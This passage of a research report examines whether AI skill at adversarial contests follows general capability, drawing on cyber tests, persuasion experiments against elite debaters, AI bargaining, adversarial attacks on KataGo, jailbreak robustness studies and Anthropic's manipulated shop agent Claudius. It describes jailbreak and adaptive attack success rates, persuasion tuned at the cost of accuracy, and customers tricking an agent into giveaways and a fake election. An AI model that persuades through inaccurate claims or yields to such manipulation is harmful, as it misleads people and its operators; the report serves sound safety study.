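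The gap between two models can also look much larger on hard tests than on easy ones. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and judged it able to attack small, weakly defended networks (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). AISI had reached a similar judgment about Mythos Preview in April. But The Decoder reports that neither Kimi K3 nor another openly available model, GLM-5.2, produced a full exploit on any of 41 tasks, while the leading American models did so on 20. AISI had earlier found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well on its cyber tests as closed models released four to seven months before it. This suggests that a lag of a few months can look like complete inability if the test is hard enough.

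*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recounts that AI agents have also broken into the live systems of companies that defend themselves. A success rate can't be calculated from these incidents because failed attempts seldom become public.

The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's view that cyber skill increasingly emerges as a by-product of general gains in autonomy and programming, without explicit training. CSIS emphasises that training favours skills that are easy to check, such as coding, and expects most other dangerous capabilities to emerge less evenly. Both accounts can be true if cyber skill depends heavily on coding, but then its quick rise is weak evidence about other contests. In the terms of Thomson's sampling theory, cyber tasks share many skills with the benchmarks developers work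 on, while negotiation may share few.

### AI persuaders against human experts

The best comparison between AI and expert humans comes from persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments run between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three experiments, each person rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation of about 14 minutes with an AI system or a human persuader, without being told which, and then rated the proposal again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with that of a control group who chatted with an AI about something non-political.

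The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters. Each had reached at least the semifinals of a major international tournament, and four were world champions. They chose the policy proposals they expected to argue best, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The persuaders also included winners of an online persuasion tournament that the researchers had run with 1,154 entrants, and professional canvassers who had each held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

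| Persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI shifted opinion by about 13 points on average, roughly 50% more than the debaters did. None of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders was above the AI average. Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48% of those who talked to AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to human persuaders, depending on the group.

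The coached debaters had spent another eight hours practising against the AI that had beaten them and studying what it would have written in their place. They wrote longer messages and made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their gain of one point was not statistically significant. (The last row of the table compares them with the AI in their own experiment. On the same basis, debaters without coaching were 6.0 points behind.)

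The AI's advantage over coached debaters disappeared when it had to write at human length and speed. It normally wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. Under the limits, the difference between them was 0.0 points (95% interval −1.7 to 1.6), and the number of factual claims the AI made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variance in persuasive effect, compared with 75% for the number of accurate claims.

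The AI's lead therefore seems to come mainly from volume, which fits poorly with the idea that growing intelligence explains it. But the slowed AI still matched some of the world's best debaters per word, which takes considerable skill. A forecaster would need to predict volume and skill separately, because AI systems could write much faster than people long before they could argue as well as champion debaters.

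In the fourth experiment, canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children for seven years competed with Claude Opus 4.6 to get people to donate part of a £1 bonus to that charity. Compared with a control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, a difference of 14.7 pence (95% interval 11.3 to 18.1).

These effects mostly faded. When the researchers contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. AI's lead over people is therefore well established at the end of a conversation but small after several months.

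The experiments are only partly adversarial. The people being persuaded may disagree strongly, but they have no goal that requires them to resist. No rival persuader argued the other side in the same conversation, as one might in an election campaign. All the conversations were in writing and between strangers, and the people being persuaded were paid survey participants. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better than the human persuaders they tested.

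Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that AI models generally lag behind humans in adversarial tasks. The AI persuaders included GPT-5.4, which the *ChessBench* summary rated at 1029, about the level of a weak club player. No single number for adversarial ability could place the same models both far below human experts at chess and above them in written argument.

Persuasion studies also roughly date when AI reached several levels of human skill. Hackenburg and colleagues cite an AI debating system from 2021 that could not match professional debaters' rhetoric, and a 2023 review in which AI was on average no more persuasive than people. Work from 2025 found that chatbots approached or surpassed ordinary crowd workers. These dates are only upper bounds, because AI may have passed each level before anyone tested it. But they make it unlikely that the lag grew much at higher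 levels of skill, as it would have if persuasion improved more slowly than general capability.

### Model scale and training for persuasion

An earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), separates how much persuasion improves with larger models from how much it improves with special training. In the study, 19 language models tried to persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. The computing power behind the models ranged over more than four orders of magnitude.

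The cleanest test used open models of different sizes that had all received the same chat-assistant training, with nothing aimed at persuasion. Each tenfold increase in computing power raised the shift in opinion by 1.83 points (95% interval 1.42 to 2.25). Ruan and colleagues found that, within most model families, a model's score on the general component also rises linearly with the logarithm of computing power. Among models trained alike, persuasion should therefore rise roughly in step with the general factor.

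Among models that companies had trained by their own methods, a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with only 0.32 points more opinion change (interval −1.18 to 1.85). The March 2025 version of GPT-4o shifted opinion by 11.76 points. GPT-4.5 and Grok-3 shifted it less, by 10.51 and 9.05 points, although outside estimates put their computing power at about 5 and 12 times that of GPT-4o.

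The August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which the researchers treat as the same size as the March version, shifted opinion by only 8.62 points. In a direct comparison, the two versions differed by 3.50 points. Across all models, the trend was 1.59 points for each tenfold increase in computing power, so the difference is equivalent to about 2.2 tenfold increases, or roughly 160 times the computing power. Evidently, how a company finishes training a model can matter more than the model's size.

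Hackenburg and colleagues also trained models directly for persuasion. In their more successful method, a second model predicted how much each candidate reply would change the person's opinion. This raised the effect of open models by 2.32 points, about what a nearly 20-fold increase in computing power would add under the trend of 1.83 points per tenfold increase. A small version of Meta's Llama 3.1 went from about 6 points to 9, matching the August version of GPT-4o, which used an estimated 50 times more computing power. Commercial models gained only 0.63 points on average, possibly because their replies vary less, which leaves the second model less to choose from.

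These results count against the strictest form of the contingent explanation, under which a larger model should not become more persuasive until somebody works on persuasion. Among identically trained models, the larger ones were more persuasive. The strictest form of the deep explanation doesn't fit well either, because persuasion training changed the score as much as a large change in scale did. The difference between the two versions of GPT-4o is more ambiguous because Hackenburg and colleagues related persuasion to computing power and not to a general index, so the March version may also have been more capable overall.

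Instructions to supply information raised the persuasive effect from 8.34 points to 10.60, but the training and instructions that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. This further complicates the link with the general factor, because most benchmarks in a general index reward correct answers. A developer could therefore make a model more persuasive while leaving its score on a general index unchanged or even lowering it.

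A model succeeds at a cyber task only if its attack works, so accuracy and success go together, much as they do on coding benchmarks. In persuasion, by contrast, a person who cannot check a claim may accept it whether or not it is accurate. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether people felt the persuader had lied or made things up.

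### Bargaining between AI agents

Haggling combines conflict with cooperation. If a seller would accept $10 for a lamp and a buyer would pay $30, both gain from any price in between, but every extra dollar for one is a dollar less for the other. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested whether a stronger model gets a better price. In December 2025, Anthropic set up a marketplace where 69 of its employees each received $100 to spend on one another's belongings. Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell, and AI agents then negotiated for them without consulting them again.

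Anthropic ran the marketplace four times in parallel. In two runs, Claude Opus 4.5, its leading model at the time, represented everyone. In the other two, each person had an even chance of being represented by the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead, and this random assignment let Anthropic compare the models fairly. Only one run counted, and its 186 deals were worth just over $4,000.

People represented by Opus completed about two more deals than people represented by Haiku. Across all 782 transactions, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku for the same item as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. An item would thus sell for about $5.13 more if Opus sold it to Haiku than if Haiku sold it to Opus, which is about a quarter of the average price of $20.05. In one case, the same seller's broken bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was the seller's agent and for $38 when Haiku was.

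Anthropic assigned the models at random, but the agents chose which deals to make, so these estimates may overstate how much better Opus negotiates if it also found better opportunities. The raw average prices are even less reliable. Items sold for $24.18 on average when Opus sold to Haiku and $18.63 when Opus sold to Opus. The estimated effect of the buyer's model is less than half of this $5.55 gap, so much of the gap probably comes from which items changed hands. An Opus seller's item was about seven percentage points more likely to sell, but that difference was not statistically significant.

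An agent's capability seems to have mattered much more than instructions to bargain hard, at least among colleagues trading small items. Sellers who gave such instructions got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. After Anthropic adjusted for this, the difference in sale price was not significant. Buyers who gave the same instructions didn't pay less either.

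The people who got worse deals didn't notice. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku, which could easily be chance. They rated deals by the two models as equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 means fair to both sides. This makes sense if a worse price still leaves both parties better off than no deal. Satisfaction surveys would therefore be a poor way to track adversarial performance in bargaining.

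All the opponents in Project Deal were Claude models, and Anthropic says it did not make the market especially competitive or adversarial, so the experiment doesn't show how either model would do against a skilled human negotiator. Because it compared only two models, it also can't show how quickly terms improve with general capability. Anthropic, which sells both models, notes that its findings resemble those of Zhu, Sun, Nian and colleagues (2025), who studied how model size affects negotiation.

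Shadarevian and colleagues found similar evidence with more models in a contract negotiation, where models that were strong in the betting games also tended to do well. The opponents in both experiments were also models, so neither experiment could reveal shared weaknesses that an experienced human buyer or seller might find.

### Which hypothesis each field fits

On undefended cyber tasks, ability follows general capability without a visible lag. Mythos Preview's cyber ability may even have been ahead of its general capability. None of the four hypotheses allows for this, though a fixed offset in the opposite direction would describe it. For contests with active defenders, AISI has published no results that could distinguish between the four hypotheses. A forecaster who applies the undefended trend to defended networks assumes that the lag is zero.

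Persuasion best fits the first hypothesis, that adversarial ability follows general capability at once. Among identically trained models, larger ones are more persuasive, which is strong evidence against the hypothesis that ability stays flat until developers train for it. AI has already passed elite debaters, so a fixed offset would have to be small, and slower growth is unlikely. The first hypothesis fits broad comparisons between weak and strong models, but it gives little help in predicting which leading model will be the most persuasive, because differences in training among these models can outweigh differences in size.

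The bargaining results fit immediate following, a fixed offset and slower growth, since a stronger model does better than a weaker one under all three. Telling them apart would require dates when models matched human negotiators of known skill, but neither experiment included human negotiators. The results count somewhat against the flat hypothesis, because Opus did better without special instructions, but Anthropic has not said whether Opus's training included negotiation.

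## Whether general capability brings resistance to exploitation

In Anthropic's marketplace and the betting-game tournament, models faced opponents who were not looking for a particular weakness. A more determined opponent would study a system, find a weak point and exploit it. Evidence from Go programs, safety tests and a real shop suggests that more capable systems resist fixed tricks better, but that capability protects much less against someone who keeps searching for new ones.

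### Go programs that lose to weak players

KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned mainly through self-play. One might expect this to remove its weaknesses, since its opponent tried to win every game. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested this expectation in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* by training programs solely to beat KataGo.

Each attacking program played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could consult KataGo's neural network to predict KataGo's replies but had no access to its internal parameters. It began against early, weak versions and moved on to stronger ones as its win rate rose.

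The first attacker exploited a technicality about how games end. It trained with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without looking ahead. A simple rule added to KataGo then closed the loophole, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games against the protected version.

Wang and colleagues repeated the training against the protected version and got a second attacker with a different method. It exploits KataGo's tendency to misjudge large ring-shaped groups of stones. KataGo normally searches ahead before each move, and the number of *visits* measures how much it searches. At 4,096 visits, which they estimate makes KataGo much stronger than the best human players, the second attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games. In a typical loss, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game.

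The attacker beats KataGo but plays Go poorly enough that amateurs beat it. KataGo beats professionals, and professionals beat amateurs, so the results form a cycle. Under the Elo formula, the attacker's 97.3% win rate against KataGo implies a lead of about 620 points, so no single rating could describe its results against both KataGo and amateurs.

People can use the method too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the attacker's game records and, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The expert also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose.

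KataGo can be both strong on average and highly exploitable because the two depend on different positions. Ring-shaped groups are rare in self-play, so KataGo had little data for learning to judge them, and misjudging them hardly affects its average results. The attacker wins by getting KataGo to build one.

Extra search makes KataGo stronger, but it lowers the attacker's win rate only slowly. The attacker won 97.3% of games at 4,096 visits, 82% at 1 million and 72% at 10 million. If the log-odds of an attacker win kept falling at the same average rate per doubling of visits, the match would be even at about 160 million visits. Ten million visits already take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, so an even match would need more than 16 hours per move. The extrapolation is rough because the last two win rates come from only 50 games each.

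### Defences against known and unknown attacks

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where the attack was under way. By May 2023, the old attacker won none of 50 games against a new KataGo network that used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of games against the same network at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different version of the same method.

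Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was KataGo's own training on hand-picked positions, which had continued and expanded. The second alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. The third replaced KataGo's neural network with a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from the network's design. They then trained new attackers against each finished defence.

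| Target | Visits per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The nine rounds produced a network that usually beat all the earlier attackers. But the last attacker, which won 42% of its games, needed only 26% of the computing power used for the defended network. Another new attacker needed less than 5% and won 81% of games at 512 visits, though only 4% at 4,096 visits. The defence therefore made KataGo harder to exploit but not safe. Most of the reliable attacks were variations on the ring-shaped groups. The differences are subtle to a human player, who would find each version about equally easy to defend against, but the network's training on one version carried over poorly to the next.

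Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated weakness, which let an attacker win 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits. They suspect that self-play is part of the problem, since playing an opponent with the same strength and reasoning does little to push a program into unusual positions. They suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or letting the program keep learning while others attack it.

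The newest network tested dates from May 2024, so the results don't show whether KataGo is still as vulnerable. Defending against a known attack took relatively little computing power. In the nine-round experiment, training the attackers took 18 times as much as training the defender. That ratio favours the defender only if the defender has seen the attack beforehand.

These results are strong evidence that skill at a contest doesn't guarantee resistance to exploitation in it. They are weaker evidence about general capability, because KataGo can only play Go. Its network is also frozen, so it can't learn from a loss before the next game. A novice can learn to defend against the attack from a short explanation, and a general language model might also be able to use one.

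### Which safety tests follow the general factor

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether benchmarks that developers present as measures of safety really measure general capability. They gave each of 26 chat models a capability score using component analysis on 12 ordinary benchmarks, where the first component explained about 71% of the variance. They then calculated the rank correlation between this score and each safety benchmark, with safety results scored so that a higher number always meant a safer model.

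The table shows their results for adversarial robustness, meaning how well a model withstands inputs designed to make it fail. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model break its safety rules. For image models, the capability score was accuracy on ImageNet, a standard photo collection.

| Test | What the model faces | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ANLI | Questions that people wrote to fool earlier models | 0.82 |
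| AdvGLUE | Standard language questions with misleading changes | 0.66 |
| AdvGLUE++ | Similar changes, optimized against newer models | 0.46 |
| Human jailbreaks | Prompts that people wrote | −0.31 |
| TAP | Jailbreaks that a language model refined | −0.43 |
| GCG | Jailbreaks from an automated text search | −0.28 |
| ImageNet-A | Unaltered photos that are hard to classify | 0.98 |
| PGD | Small changes calculated to mislead the image model | −0.42 |

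For comparison, the ordinary capability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another. ANLI (Adversarial Natural Language Inference) therefore follows the general factor at least as closely as a typical capability test does, despite its name.

ANLI and AdvGLUE are fixed tests. Their designers chose or altered questions to defeat the models of their time, and the questions have not changed since, so for later models they are ordinary hard questions. Ren and colleagues checked this for AdvGLUE by testing models on the original, unaltered questions. The correlation with capability was 0.62, compared with 0.66 for the altered version, so the misleading changes hardly affected what the test measured. ImageNet-A works the same way with photos.

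Unlike a static test, PGD lets the attacker calculate new changes to an image for the particular model under attack. If the model gets better at ordinary photos, the attacker can adapt to the improved version. Ren and colleagues conclude that scores on static tests follow capability more closely than scores under dynamic attacks do.

That distinction doesn't fully explain the jailbreak results, because Ren and colleagues used jailbreaks prepared in advance rather than tailored to each model. How the tests are scored probably matters too. General capability helps a model get the right answers on ANLI, but a jailbreak test measures whether the model complies, which depends on how the developer trained it to refuse. A weak model may also look safe because it can't produce a useful answer to a harmful request, which would push the correlation below zero.

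The negative correlations are too uncertain to show that capability makes models easier to exploit. With 26 models, a correlation of −0.31 has a 95% interval from roughly −0.63 to 0.08, and the interval for even the strongest, −0.43, only just excludes zero. The PGD figure comes from 63 image models, all trained against such attacks, so it may not apply to ordinary image models. The safer conclusion is that general capability explained little of the variance in jailbreak resistance, at most about 18%.

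Ren and colleagues also list intuitive arguments on both sides and warn against relying on any of them. One argument is that a superintelligent system would obviously not fall for trivial tricks. Another is that optical illusions still fool people, and that attackers get better as defenders do.

### Larger and newer models

Studies from 2025 and 2026 mostly show the same split between fixed and adaptive attacks. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) covers image models facing random noise, hidden patches and corrupted pictures, none of which adapt to the model. The success rate of these attacks fell by about 13 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the number of parameters, from about 34% at 100 million to 21% at a billion under the fitted formula.

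For text, *FLUKE* (2025) compares three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 on school mathematics problems with altered wording. Spelling changes had a disruption score of 10% for the model with 8 billion parameters and 2% for the one with 70 billion. Negation changes, which alter the meaning, still scored 17% for the 70-billion model and 18% for the 405-billion model. Scale therefore helped much more with superficial changes than with changes in meaning.

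*Bigger Is Safer* (2026), which covers 21 pretrained language models, makes the clearest case for scale. The models had to learn a task from examples in the prompt, some with deliberately wrong labels. Larger models tolerated more wrong labels, but only once they could do the task at all. Models that scored below 70% with correct labels had almost no robustness. Some minimum capability may therefore be necessary for resistance but not sufficient. The wrong labels were also set in advance, so they didn't change in response to a model's answers.

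Results are less encouraging for attacks that adapt to the model. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) tests reward models, which score other models' answers during training. The middle of three model sizes was generally the hardest to fool, and one type of attack succeeded more often as model size increased. In *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (2025), adaptive attacks over several turns of conversation succeeded between 42% and 100% of the time against ten leading models, with no systematic relation to model scale. However, attacks on one model succeeded only 42% of the time when it reasoned at length before answering, compared with 97% when it did not.

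The main change since 2024 is that longer reasoning makes models harder to exploit, though not safe. Extra search has a similar effect on KataGo, and in both cases the system spends more computing power on each decision. Developers have improved general capability partly through longer reasoning, so some resistance may now come with the general factor. But the comparison involves a single model, and attackers may find ways to target the reasoning itself.

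None of these five studies compares robustness with a broad index such as the ECI. Most use model size instead, so they could miss a link between general capability and robustness that size doesn't capture.

### Anthropic's shop

Exploiting a model that runs a business takes no technical skill, because customers can talk to it. In spring 2025, Anthropic and the AI testing company Andon Labs put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The model, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers over Slack. In *Project Vend*, the software developer Simon Willison quotes its instructions, which were to make a profit and avoid bankruptcy.

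Almost all the customers were Anthropic employees, many of whom immediately tried to make Claudius misbehave. They talked it into handing out discount codes, lowering prices it had already quoted and giving away items from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. It offered a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who by one customer's estimate made up 99% of its customers. When that customer questioned the discount, Claudius announced that it would end discount codes, but it offered them again within days. The shop's biggest loss came from metal cubes that it sold for less than it had paid. Claudius did refuse requests for sensitive items and for instructions to make harmful substances, the kind of misuse that developers commonly train models to refuse.

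Some of Claudius's failures had nothing to do with opponents. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs $15 online, and Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It also told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist. Such mistakes would lose money even with honest customers, so the losses can't all count as exploitation.

Andon Labs had already built a simulated counterpart, described in *Vending-Bench* (2025). Claude 3.5 Sonnet managed the simulated vending machine well in its best run. Its shortest run ended after about 18 simulated days because it treated orders as delivered before they arrived, failed to stock the machine and then tried to close the business. Its good and bad runs thus differed in how well it kept track of events, which is closer to what long fixed tasks test. According to *AutoVend* (2026), the newer Vending-Bench 2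 extends the simulation to a full year, and in its Arena several agents compete, each running one machine. Competing for sales is a real contest, but it differs from dealing with a customer who invents a story to get free stock.

The second phase of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), published in December, tested whether better models and tools would fix the real shop. Claudius, the agent running the shop, used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. It could now see what it had paid for each item, check prices with a web browser and collect payment before ordering. Anthropic also prompted it to look up costs and delivery times before quoting a price, one of the most effective changes. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London.

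After Anthropic introduced a second AI agent as chief executive, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But the agent refused more than 100 requests for lenient treatment and approved about eight times as many. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled store credits. Anthropic thinks the business may have started to make money in spite of this agent, which ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots.

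Employees could still manipulate the improved shop. One claimed without evidence that a whole department had voted on a name for the chief executive, and Claudius accepted the claim. It then announced that another employee had been elected chief executive, and the project's organizers had to step in. Other employees tried to buy gold bars below the market price. When Anthropic handed the shop to reporters at the Wall Street Journal, they also got free goods.

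### Whether training will close the gap

After the first phase, Anthropic argued that most of the failures had clear remedies, such as better tools, firmer instructions, training that rewards sound business decisions, and general improvements in the models. It suspected that training Claude to be helpful had made it too willing to agree to customers' requests. On this view, the shop's weakness came from a trained habit that developers could change, not from a limit on the model's ability.

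The second phase supports part of this. The shop became much better at honest business within months, although Anthropic hadn't trained a model for shopkeeping. But Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the instructions together, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from general capability. Employees had also grown tired of pressing for discounts, which probably made the later figures look better. They could still manipulate the shop, but Anthropic hadn't added any new defences against manipulation, so their success doesn't show that such defences would fail.

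The two reports came out six months apart. If task horizons double every four months, they grow about 2.8-fold in six months. A forecaster could reasonably have used that growth to predict that the shop would become more competent, but the growth would have been a poor guide to whether customers could still trick the shop.

How quickly such gaps close depends on whether a fix for one trick also works on others. Training against particular positions protected KataGo from known attacks but not from new variations. Language models may generalize better, because they can follow a broad instruction such as "don't accept claims about votes without evidence". Longer reasoning also seems to help, without separate training against each trick.

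A partial fix helps much less against opponents who share information. Suppose an update blocks nine of the ten tricks that work on a shop. If each customer tries one trick at random and gives up, losses fall by 90%. If customers tell one another what works, they all switch to the tenth trick and losses barely fall. Anthropic saw some of this in its own office, where employees who got tired of asking for discounts moved on to other methods.
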